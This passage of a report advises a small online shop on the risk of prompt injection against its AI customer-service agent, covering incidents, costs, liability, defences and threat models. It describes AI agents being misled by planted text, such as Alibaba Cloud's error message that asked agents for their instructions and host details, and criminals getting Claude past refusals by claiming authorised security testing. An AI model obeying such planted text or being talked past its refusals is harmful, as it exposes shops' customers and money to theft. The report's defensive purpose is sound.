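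These counts miss attacks that use unfamiliar wording. They are also a poor guide to the example shop's risk, because its agent reads emails, chats and invoices instead of random web pages. The closest match to those messages is text that visitors posted on other people's sites, such as comments, which accounted for only 220 of the 12,075 instructions in the archive. Nobody has published a comparable count for small firms' inboxes.

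### Tools for sale

In the summer of 2026, the email security company Proofpoint reported that criminals were selling software for planting instructions. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) says that discussion on closed forums had moved beyond theory and that sellers were developing and advertising tools and services. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered the same research in August. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month.

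The prices matter because a subscription would let someone with little skill try an attack that previously required research. However, an advertisement doesn't prove that a tool works or that anyone has bought it, and Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks.

Some attackers try to steal money directly. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. This text would have little effect on the example shop's agent, which can't make payments. An agent that buys supplies online would be more exposed.

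### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

Planted instructions can also come from a legitimate supplier. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud admitted that its official command-line tool, which customers use to manage their rented computers and databases, had returned prompts meant for AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how a developer discovered this. After about an hour of normal use, some of the developer's requests began to fail. Instead of ordinary errors, the tool returned a long English text telling the agent to send back:

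- the computer's login name, an email address and the public internet address;
- the agent's name and model;
- the location of the project's code;
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools.

Alibaba Cloud said that a high rate of requests had triggered a defence against automated abuse, and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to stop returning such defences as prompts. Its explanation is incomplete, because the developer also got the text after a single request with the tool's exact identifier.

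The developer didn't supply the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the problem. The incident therefore counts as an attempt to obtain data, with no known loss.

The text came from an unusual source for a small firm, an error message from a supplier. The developer found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, so the connection was genuine. A certificate identifies the server that sent a message, but it doesn't make the contents safe for an agent to obey. An owner who treats only customers' messages as outside text would overlook a supplier's error message.

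### Confirmed losses are rare

None of these counts identifies a small firm that lost money or customer records because its agent followed planted text, and well-documented public cases are hard to find. The known losses at small firms had other causes. PocketOS lost its database, but no attacker was involved, and the British owner whose chatbot offered 80% off cancelled the order. The Drift theft used stolen tokens, and the victims named in the press were mostly large companies.

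Some articles present attempted attacks as losses. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) cites Google and Forcepoint for the claim that attackers are now using planted text against working systems and stealing data and credentials. Google's post reports planted text on websites, but it does not report successful thefts from companies whose systems read it. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells data access controls.

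The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because few small firms had agents until recently, and even a firm that notices a theft may record it as a hacked mailbox or ordinary refund fraud. If 10,000 small firms in a country used agents and 1% of them suffered a theft each year, there would be 100 victims, and journalists might never hear of any of them. The evidence rules out thefts so widespread that everyone would have noticed, but we can't tell from it whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.01%.

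### The ordinary baseline

Far more is known about ordinary cybercrime. In the UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, 43% of businesses overall, 67% of medium-sized firms and 74% of large firms had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Of the businesses affected, 85% had received phishing, fraudulent messages that try to get people to reveal passwords, open harmful files or send money.

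These figures also count attempts that did no harm, such as a phishing email that a firm received and deleted. About 1% of businesses reported ransomware, where criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. The average cost of the most disruptive incident was about £1,600, or £3,550 excluding incidents that cost nothing. A firm could lose more than the average, which can hide a few very expensive cases.

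Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers confirmed breaches, in which somebody obtained data. Attackers got in with stolen credentials in 22% of them, through software flaws in 20% and by phishing in 16%. At small and medium-sized organisations, 88% of breaches involved ransomware, compared with 39% at large ones.

Among breaches where the victim's size was known, Verizon counted 2,842 at small and medium-sized organisations and 751 at large ones, so about 79% of these victims were small or medium-sized. But Verizon's category includes organisations with up to 1,000 staff, and these vastly outnumber large ones. If a country has 99 small firms for every large one, and 79% of the victims are small, the average large firm is about 26 times as likely to be a victim as the average small one. The British survey also found that larger firms report more attacks, though they may be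 better at noticing them.

So most victims can be small firms even though any one small firm is less likely to be a victim than a large one. Neither source reports attacks through AI agents separately, and both cover a period when few firms had such agents.

### "We are too small to be a target"

An owner who says this usually assumes that attackers choose victims one by one, that each attempt takes effort, and that a small firm isn't worth it.

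Attackers often don't choose their victims one by one. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports on a criminal who used a team of AI agents to collect other people's login details. Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would be one every eleven seconds, too fast for a person to consider whose they were. The criminal can decide afterwards which accounts are useful.

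Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a case that the research group OALABS published in June 2026. The researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions after the attacker left AI agents on somebody else's server. The attacker gave vague orders, such as "recon this", and Claude looked for exposed services, wrote code to exploit them and collected data. It also wrote a report on each successful break-in, estimating how much the stolen data might be worth. The attacker could therefore break in before knowing whether the victim had anything valuable.

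The premise about effort is also weaker than it used to be. The attacker in that case seemed to have little technical skill and made elementary mistakes, such as asking Claude to edit a CV with a full name on it. The attacker still got round most refusals by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. Across the sessions, Claude raised only nine policy violations and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, raised one.

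In September 2026, the security company Gambit Security reported a larger case. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the agents also installed payment skimmers on retail websites. A skimmer is code that copies customers' card details at the checkout. The case shows a danger to online shops, but "retail" includes both one-person shops and supermarket chains, so it is unclear how many of the victims were small.

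In both cases, the criminals were using the agents themselves. The reports are evidence that breaking into companies has become easier, but not that criminals are getting in through their victims' agents. They would be just as relevant to a shop with no AI. In the 14-company case, the attacker did steal agents by copying Claude installations from other people, including a software developer, but used them as tools for the break-ins, not as the way into the 14 companies.

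Breaking into a business still takes work, even with AI. In eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*, Gambit's Eyal Sela estimates that AI made one group 30% to 50% faster, and many of its commands failed at first. Working 50% faster cuts a 30-hour break-in to 20 hours, still too much work for a shop with little to steal. But Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels now use AI to develop attacks, so more people may be willing to do that work.

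Whether a small firm is worth attacking depends on the cost of one more attempt. An attack pays on average if

*p* × *g* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *g* is what the criminal gains and *c* is the cost of the attempt. Suppose a criminal rents a $150 tool for a month and sends one message to each of 10,000 shops. The tool costs 1.5 cents per shop, and a single successful fraud worth $500 would pay for it three times over. The criminal would also need the shops' addresses and a safe way to collect the money, and many of the shops would have no suitable agent. But the small size of each shop would hardly matter.

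An attacker who has to study the example shop for a week needs a much larger reward. The owner is probably right that nobody will spend that long, so the most carefully tailored attacks are unlikely. But this doesn't mean that general attacks that take little effort are also unlikely.

Stolen data isn't always easy to turn into money. The logs from the 14 companies contain no proof that the attacker earned anything, although Claude and Codex eventually suggested extortion, selling the data and invoice fraud. The victims have to investigate the break-in and replace their passwords whether or not the attacker makes a profit.

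### The case for dealing with passwords first

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that a small firm should spend its first hour on phishing and stolen passwords. Phishing affected about 37% of British businesses in the 2025 survey, while examples of losses through planted text are hard to find. Comparing models' resistance to prompt injection is a poor use of that hour if only a reused password protects the firm's mailbox.

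This argument is right about the first hour. A second login step on the mailbox protects against a common attack. It also protects the agent, because someone who takes over the owner's account can usually change the agent's settings or connect a new agent. Phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details stops invoice fraud whether a criminal deceives the agent or the owner.

The owner still needs to secure the agent eventually, because a second login step won't stop it from reading 40,000 records with a token it already has. The survey figures also don't describe the shop's own risk very well, since most of the firms surveyed had no agent that could issue refunds at night. The owner could spend the second hour reducing the agent's permissions, which doesn't require knowing how common attacks are.

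### Who pays first

The person harmed usually turns to the shop, because that is the business they know. The shop may then try to recover some of its loss from somebody else:

| Loss | Who pays first | Who might pay some of it back |
|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refund | The shop | The customer, if the shop can prove dishonesty |
| Parcel sent to a false address | The shop, which usually owes the customer a replacement | An insurer, if the loss is large enough |
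| Payment to a false supplier account | The shop, which usually still owes the supplier | The bank or an insurer |
| Copied customer records | The shop, for the investigation and notices | The agent's vendor or a cyber insurer |
| A promise the agent shouldn't have made | The shop, if the promise binds it | An insurer, unless the policy excludes AI |

Bank refunds are less certain for businesses than for consumers. In Britain, banks have had to reimburse many victims of transfer fraud since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim. Among businesses, the rule covers only those with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The example shop has 12 staff, so it would not be covered.

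### Seventy-two hours after a data breach

European and British data protection law requires a firm to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. The firm doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk, but it must still record it. If the risk to people is high, the firm must also tell them without undue delay.

The 72 hours include weekends. A shop that discovers at 5 p.m. on Friday that its agent has sent out customer records has until 5 p.m. on Monday to report it. The shop can file an incomplete report and add details later. The report should describe what happened, roughly how many people and records are involved, the likely consequences and what the shop is doing about them.

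Good logs save money by narrowing down who has to be informed. If the shop can show that the agent read only 30 records, it may have only 30 people to inform. Otherwise, it may have to assume that all 40,000 customers are affected. If just 1% of them wrote back and each reply took ten minutes, the staff would need about 67 hours to answer them.

The agent's vendor normally processes the data on the shop's behalf, so it has to tell the shop about a breach without undue delay. The law sets no fixed number of hours for this, but a contract can. The shop then has to tell the regulator, generally within 72 hours of hearing from the vendor. Those hours could run out while the vendor's warning sits unread in the owner's inbox.

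Under EU rules, a business that fails to report a breach can face a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators must keep fines proportionate, so a 12-person shop is unlikely to face anything close to the maximum. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, but the current duty remains unless the proposal becomes law. The United States has no single equivalent, and each state sets its own rules.

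### When the agent makes a promise

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held an airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt needed to travel after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But Air Canada didn't allow applications after travel, as another page on its website explained.

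Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

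The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Moffatt had relied honestly on a believable answer. A customer who spends an hour talking an agent into an 80% discount has a weaker case, because courts in England and similar systems generally don't let people enforce an offer that they knew was a mistake. The shop would still have to prove what the customer knew, which might be impossible for a 20% discount.

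Later rulings haven't always held companies to what their chatbots say. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim from a user after a chatbot gave wrong information about a university and offered 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court didn't treat the chatbot's offer as a promise by the company. However, that was a general-purpose chatbot answering about a university unrelated to the company. The example shop's agent answers from the shop's address about the shop's own goods, so the shop's position is much closer to Air Canada's.

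### Suppliers' caps and insurers' exclusions

Many software contracts limit the vendor's total liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the shop pays $100 a month for its agent, it could recover at most $1,200 under such a contract, even if the vendor caused the theft of all 40,000 records. Some contracts set a higher limit for data breaches, and courts in some countries can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap. But a lawsuit could easily cost the shop more than it would recover.

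The cap applies between the shop and its vendor and doesn't reduce what customers can claim. Under European and British data protection law, a customer can seek full compensation from the shop if the shop is at all responsible for the damage. The shop can then try to recover the vendor's share, but the cap may limit how much it gets back.

Insurance could cover the loss, but some insurers are excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for other kinds of business liability, including claims over professional mistakes. A firm's new policy may have such an exclusion even if last year's had none.

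Verisk's exclusions may have little effect on coverage for stolen customer records, because many general liability policies already excluded data breaches. A shop normally needs cyber insurance to cover a data breach, and a crime policy or an added clause to cover diverted payments. By contrast, some cyber insurers explicitly cover security failures that involve AI.

Whether an insurer pays a claim can depend on the details of the policy. Some policies cover invoice fraud only if the firm confirmed the new bank details by phone, so a loss might not be covered if the agent changed the details by itself. Others treat money taken by a thief differently from money an employee sends willingly, and in the example shop the owner sends the payment. The owner should describe the agent's permissions to the insurer and ask in writing whether the policy covers both theft of records through the agent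 and a payment based on details the agent changed.

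## Which protections work and what they cost

Filters and better models make it harder for outside text to mislead an agent, which reduces *s*, the share of attacks that succeed, in the formula *a* × *s* × *d*. Tighter permissions and outside checks mostly reduce *d*, the damage a misled agent can do. Nearly all of these protections have a drawback, usually extra staff time or tasks that the agent can no longer complete.

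### Making the agent harder to mislead

An input filter checks outside text before it reaches the agent's model. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to delete planted instructions and keep the rest of the text. This filter cut the average attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, and the protected models performed about 1% worse on normal tasks.

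Filters work poorly when outside text contains instructions that the agent should follow. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on 60 simulated tasks in which websites and emails contained helpful directions, such as a request to log in first. With two of the three filters they tried, agents completed at most 12% of the tasks even without an attack. The third, PromptGuard2, discarded a whole document if it found a planted instruction in it. With this filter, an agent running GPT-4o completed 60% of its tasks without an attack and 21% during one. Li and colleagues didn't test DataFilter, which removes only the suspicious sentences. Almost every customer email to the example shop contains a request, so an overcautious filter could harm the shop more than most attackers would.

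The agent's software can also mark outside text with special symbols to help the model tell it apart from the owner's instructions. In Li and colleagues' tests, marking reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 38% to 28%, but the rate rose from 12% to 15% on the open-weight model Llama 3.3. In *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same technique cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested from 45% to under 1%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack fell from 85% to 63%. Marking is a poor defence to rely on because its results are so uneven.

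Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text. *AgentDyn* tested Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained this way, and found that attacks succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 12% for the original. The trained version also completed 55% of its tasks, while the original completed only 10%. The comparison may understate the benefit of the training, because a model that fails at most of its user's tasks probably also fails at many of the attacker's.

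Choosing a newer model can help more than protecting an old one. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against each of five models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, though they warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. A low rate can be misleading when the model is weak. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded only 2.1% of the time, but the model completed just 28% of its ordinary tasks.

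*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them. Wang and colleagues accept that the most advanced attackers could probably defeat their filter too. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk.

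### Fewer permissions and more checks

Removing a permission works however the attacker words the message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious result it can produce before an independent decision is needed. The example shop's agent can change a supplier's bank details without any such decision. If suppliers change banks ten times a year and each change takes a person 15 minutes, removing that permission adds two and a half hours of work a year.

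Tools that narrow an agent's permissions automatically can be less reliable than a simple list of permissions. Progent, one of the defences tested in *AgentDyn*, adjusts permissions as the agent works. With GPT-4o, it reduced the share of completed tasks from 53% to 7%, because over a long task it ended up blocking almost every tool the agent needed. An owner who removes one permission that customer service never uses is unlikely to cause that problem.

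The systems that an agent uses can also check every request themselves. OpenAI recommends this because a valid token shows only that an agent may connect to a system, not that a particular action is part of its job. In its example, an invoice agent tries to pay for the renewal of a subscription that is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to renew a contract. In the shop, the main check would be that an order belongs to the logged-in customer. Customers who write by email would then have to log in first, which some would find annoying.

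*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a strict version of such checks on agents that run commands on a computer. Separate components plan an action, compare it with a policy, carry it out and record it. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the system also refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. The shop's check should make far fewer mistakes, because whether an order belongs to a customer is a yes-or-no question, while rules for every command a computer accepts are difficult to write.

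### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test for deciding which agents need supervision. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

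An agent that needs all three should have a person approve its actions, or some other reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers changes inside the firm's own systems, so the rule applies to false refunds as well as stolen data. The shop's agent has all three properties. The owner could remove any one of them:

| Without | The agent could still | Staff would have to |
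|---|---|---|
| A | Carry out requests that staff have written themselves | Read every customer email |
| B | Answer questions about opening hours and returns | Handle anything about a particular order |
| C | Look up the order and draft a reply | Send each reply and make each change |

Meta counts properties per session, so an agent can start a new session with a different pair, as long as its memory doesn't carry over a stranger's text. Meta also says the rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes or excessive permissions, and a design that follows it can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

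The rule also doesn't account for how much an agent can reach. An agent has property B whether it can read only the logged-in customer's order or all 40,000 records. An owner who can't give up any of the properties can still greatly narrow the scope of B and C.

### Separating reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they describe six designs for agents that do less:

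| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the contents of a call, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a limited answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about their own document |
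| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Falsify what the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | The same, within the steps of the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | Influence what the agent looks up, but not how it words the answer |

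For a shop's customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector or context minimisation. With an action selector, the chatbot chooses from a fixed list of actions, which might include sending a link to the customer's last order or to the page for changing a password. A person would have to handle any request that the list doesn't cover.

### One email through CaMeL

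CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known system that has the model write a program. Suppose a customer asks where order 4417 is, and the email ends with a planted paragraph telling the agent to send the customer list to a stranger. CaMeL could handle it like this:

1. A planning model receives the owner's instruction to answer the new email with the delivery status of the order it mentions. It also receives a list of tools, but not the email.
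2. The planning model writes a short program, here in simplified form:

```
email  = get_new_email()
number = reader("Find the order number", email)
order  = look_up_order(number)
reply  = reader("Write a reply with this status", order.status)
send_email(email.sender, reply)
```

3. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. At `reader`, it passes the email to a second model, which has no tools and returns 4417.
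4. The software looks up the order. It labels the result with its source and the people who may see it.
5. The second model writes a reply from the delivery status.
6. Before sending the reply, the software compares the labels with the shop's policy, which might allow order details to go only to the customer who placed the order. This customer did, so the email goes out.

The second model reads the planted paragraph and may try to follow its instructions. But the program has no line that fetches the customer list, and the second model can't add one.

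The attacker could still get the second model to return 5120, the number of somebody else's order. The policy check in step 6 would then stop the reply. Without that check, the attacker would learn that order's status, but not the contents of the whole database.

### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in teams of agents, leaving out its policy checks because the results would have depended on which policies they chose. On 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. On a separate set of tasks, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

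Nearly all of that reduction came from the older models. Attacks rarely or never succeeded against Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so a firm using them would have lost about 13 tasks in a hundred for a barely measurable gain in security. The best argument for using CaMeL anyway is that its protection doesn't depend on the wording of the attack, so a cleverer message next year won't be able to add a line to the program either.

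*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its performance on a set of banking tasks. In *AgentDyn*, CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four main models tested, although three of those models completed 52% to 60% without it. Li and colleagues designed every AgentDyn task so that the agent must change its plan after reading something, which only 6 of the 97 tasks in the older benchmark AgentDojo require.

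The shop's emails probably fall between those two benchmarks. A question about a late parcel fits a program written in advance, but an email that also reports a broken lamp and asks for an exchange may not. A developer could have the second model sort emails into a few types, each with its own program, and pass the rest to staff. An attacker could then influence which program runs but could not write a new one.

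Peters-Gill and colleagues have since shown that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. The first agent put text from a database into its message. The second treated the whole message as instructions from its user and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Their fix, which sends outside text through a separate channel, stopped every attack in their test but lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points.

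Garby and colleagues found that private data could sometimes get past CaMeL's labels. They built an agent on a small programming language and used a computer-checked proof to verify the language's security properties. With its checks always on, the agent did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The large drop in CaMeL's task performance when its checks are on may therefore come from its particular design. A small firm would still need a developer to use any of these systems.

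### Does human approval work?

Many products ask a person to approve risky actions, but people often approve without looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks with an agent. In each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

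Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with that check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't risking their own files, while a shop owner approving refunds would be risking the shop's money. But other evidence points the same way. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically.

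People judge an agent's requests better when they can see what the action will do. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny such requests (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). In one scenario, the agent may send an auditor only summary totals, but planted text gets it to copy full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so an approver who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

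Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
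| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The improvement from the first row to the last is large, though the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. For the shop, "Send this email?" is a poor prompt because it gives the owner no reason to stop the email. A better one would be "This reply contains 312 customers' addresses and goes to someone who has never ordered."

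Jing's system also ties each approval to the exact command and accepts it only once, so the agent can't get approval for one action and then perform another.

Setting rules in advance weakened protection in one experiment, though it may reduce the number of prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of these. People who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 20 percentage points fewer.

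The users had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They still felt in control. Some of those actions were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so approving them wasn't always a serious mistake. For supplier bank details, the shop's owner would do better to choose "never" than to choose "ask me" and rely on being alert when the request comes.

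The number of prompts also has to stay low. If the agent writes 60 replies a day and each takes 33 seconds to check, the owner spends 33 minutes approving emails and will probably start approving them without reading well before the last one. If the agent asks only about refunds above $100, there might be one prompt a day. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another way to reduce prompts, in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans may have been unhelpful rather than dangerous, but the users were evidently reading them.

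### Recovering from a mistake

Some attacks will get through, and the shop then needs to find out what happened. OpenAI recommends keeping records that connect the person who started a task with the agent, its action and the result. The shop also has to keep these records long enough, because if a vendor discovers a break-in after three months, logs that go back only 30 days won't show which customers to warn.

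Cutting off the agent should stop it from getting new tokens, end the tasks it is already running and cancel its access in every connected system. OpenAI advises checking that this has happened. The owner can test it by revoking the agent's access to the order system and then asking the agent to look up an order. If the agent still finds one, another token is active.

Backups help with deleted or altered records, but only if the agent can't delete the backups too, as one did at PocketOS. The shop should keep a copy in a separate account that none of the agent's tokens can open. A nightly backup would limit the loss to about a day's work, or 150 orders. If the shop had to go back to a three-month-old copy, as PocketOS first did, it would lose about 13,500 orders.

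An untested backup may be incomplete or take days to restore. Once or twice a year, someone should restore the backup to a spare system, time the process and check a few recent orders. The shop should also keep some older copies, because if an attacker changed a supplier's account number five weeks ago, every backup since then will contain the wrong number. Backups can't recover money that has left the shop or undo a leak of private data.

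### What a small firm can switch on

In bought software, the available settings vary by product, but this is the usual position:

| Protection | How a small firm gets it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and marking | Ask the supplier | Some genuine messages fail |
| Trained or newer model | Choose it in the settings if possible, otherwise ask the supplier | Perhaps a higher fee |
| Fewer permissions | Switch off connections or individual actions, or ask the supplier if the product demands them all | Staff do the removed tasks |
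| Identity check on every request | Ask the supplier, or hire a developer for a custom-built shop | Customers have to log in |
| Rule of Two | Leave out a connection or use a draft-only setting | Staff finish more of the work |
| Separate reading and acting | Ask the supplier, or hire a developer | Unusual requests go to staff |
| CaMeL | Hire a developer | Fewer completed tasks |
| Human approval | Often a setting, but ask the supplier what the prompt shows | Staff time and attention |
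| Automated check of actions | Sometimes a setting, otherwise ask the supplier | Some missed attacks and wrongly blocked actions |
| Logs | Often a setting, but ask the supplier how long it keeps them | Storage, and time to read them |
| Revoking tokens | Use the connected system's settings | The agent stops working |
| Tested backups | Export the data regularly, and ask the supplier how to restore it | A few hours a year |

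Anthropic announced in October 2026 that its automated check would become the default in most Claude apps, including on its Team plan, so some small firms will get one without doing anything. A firm that buys its agent from another vendor can't assume the check is included, even if the agent runs on Claude.

### Tasks to keep away from an agent

Like the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, David C would keep some tasks away from AI, namely those where the firm can't tolerate the risk that remains after all these protections. An owner can make a rough comparison for each task. The agent is worth using if

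*v* > *q* × *L*,

where *v* is what it saves in a year, *q* is the extra yearly chance of a serious loss and *L* is the size of that loss.

Letting the agent change suppliers' bank details saves the shop two and a half hours a year, or $75 at $30 an hour. If a fraud would cost $12,000, using the agent for this is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly chance of fraud by less than 0.6 percentage points. Nobody can show that the risk is that low, so a person should do this job.

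If the shop gets 40 delivery questions a day and each takes three minutes to answer, an agent that handles them saves two hours a day, worth about $18,000 over 300 working days. If the agent can read only the logged-in customer's order, it is unlikely to cause a loss anywhere near that size.

Keeping a task away from the agent may not make it safer, because people make mistakes too. A tired bookkeeper can believe a forged invoice, so *q* includes only the risk the agent adds. Banning agents altogether can also backfire if employees start pasting customers' emails into AI tools the owner doesn't know about.

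The owner should compare the agent with ordinary software as well as with staff. A tracking link in the dispatch email answers many delivery questions before customers ask them, and attackers can't manipulate it with planted text. If the link halves the questions, it also halves what the agent can save, to about $9,000 a year.

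## A threat model worked through for one small shop

The owner can weigh what an agent saves against what it risks for one task at a time. But the example shop's agent reads five kinds of text with all six permissions available each time, so the owner also needs a threat model for the whole set-up. Security specialists have published several methods for making one. Most methods assume a technical team, which a shop with 12 staff doesn't have, but the owner can borrow the useful parts.

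### Four published methods

Four well-known methods are Microsoft's STRIDE; the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, an open-source security community; MAESTRO from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body; and TS 104 223 from ETSI, a European standards organisation.

| Method | What its users work out | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Which of six kinds of threat apply to each part of the system | A meeting of at least two hours with developers, testers and security staff |
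| OWASP's Top 10 | Which of ten common risks apply to the agent | Quick to read, but many of the fixes need a developer |
| MAESTRO | What could go wrong in each of seven layers of the system, and between layers | 30 minutes for a short version, far more for the full one |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Whether the firm meets 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal | 72 requirements, some of them permanent duties |

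STRIDE stands for spoofing (claiming a false identity), tampering, repudiation (doing something and then denying it), information disclosure, denial of service (overloading or crashing a system) and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one shouldn't have). Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends drawing a diagram of how data moves through the system and checking each part against the six categories. This checklist helps beginners, who might otherwise miss a category, but Microsoft warns that it does not replace thinking like an attacker.

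Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE leaves out threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data. That matters little to the shop, which hasn't trained a model. *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE*, from the security company Bishop Fox, makes the more relevant criticism that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time, so it has no obvious place in the diagram. The owner can work around this by treating the agent as if it acted for whoever wrote the text it is reading.

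OWASP (2025) published its list in December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. Some of them work for companies that sell protection for agents, but the reviewers also included people from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. The list makes a good checklist for the shop:

| OWASP's risk | In the example shop |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text in an email, chat, invoice or review |
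| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | A refund that the agent has permission to issue but shouldn't |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | A stranger using the agent's access to 40,000 records |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An altered connector |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Doesn't apply, because the agent can't run code |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | A false note, if the product has a memory |
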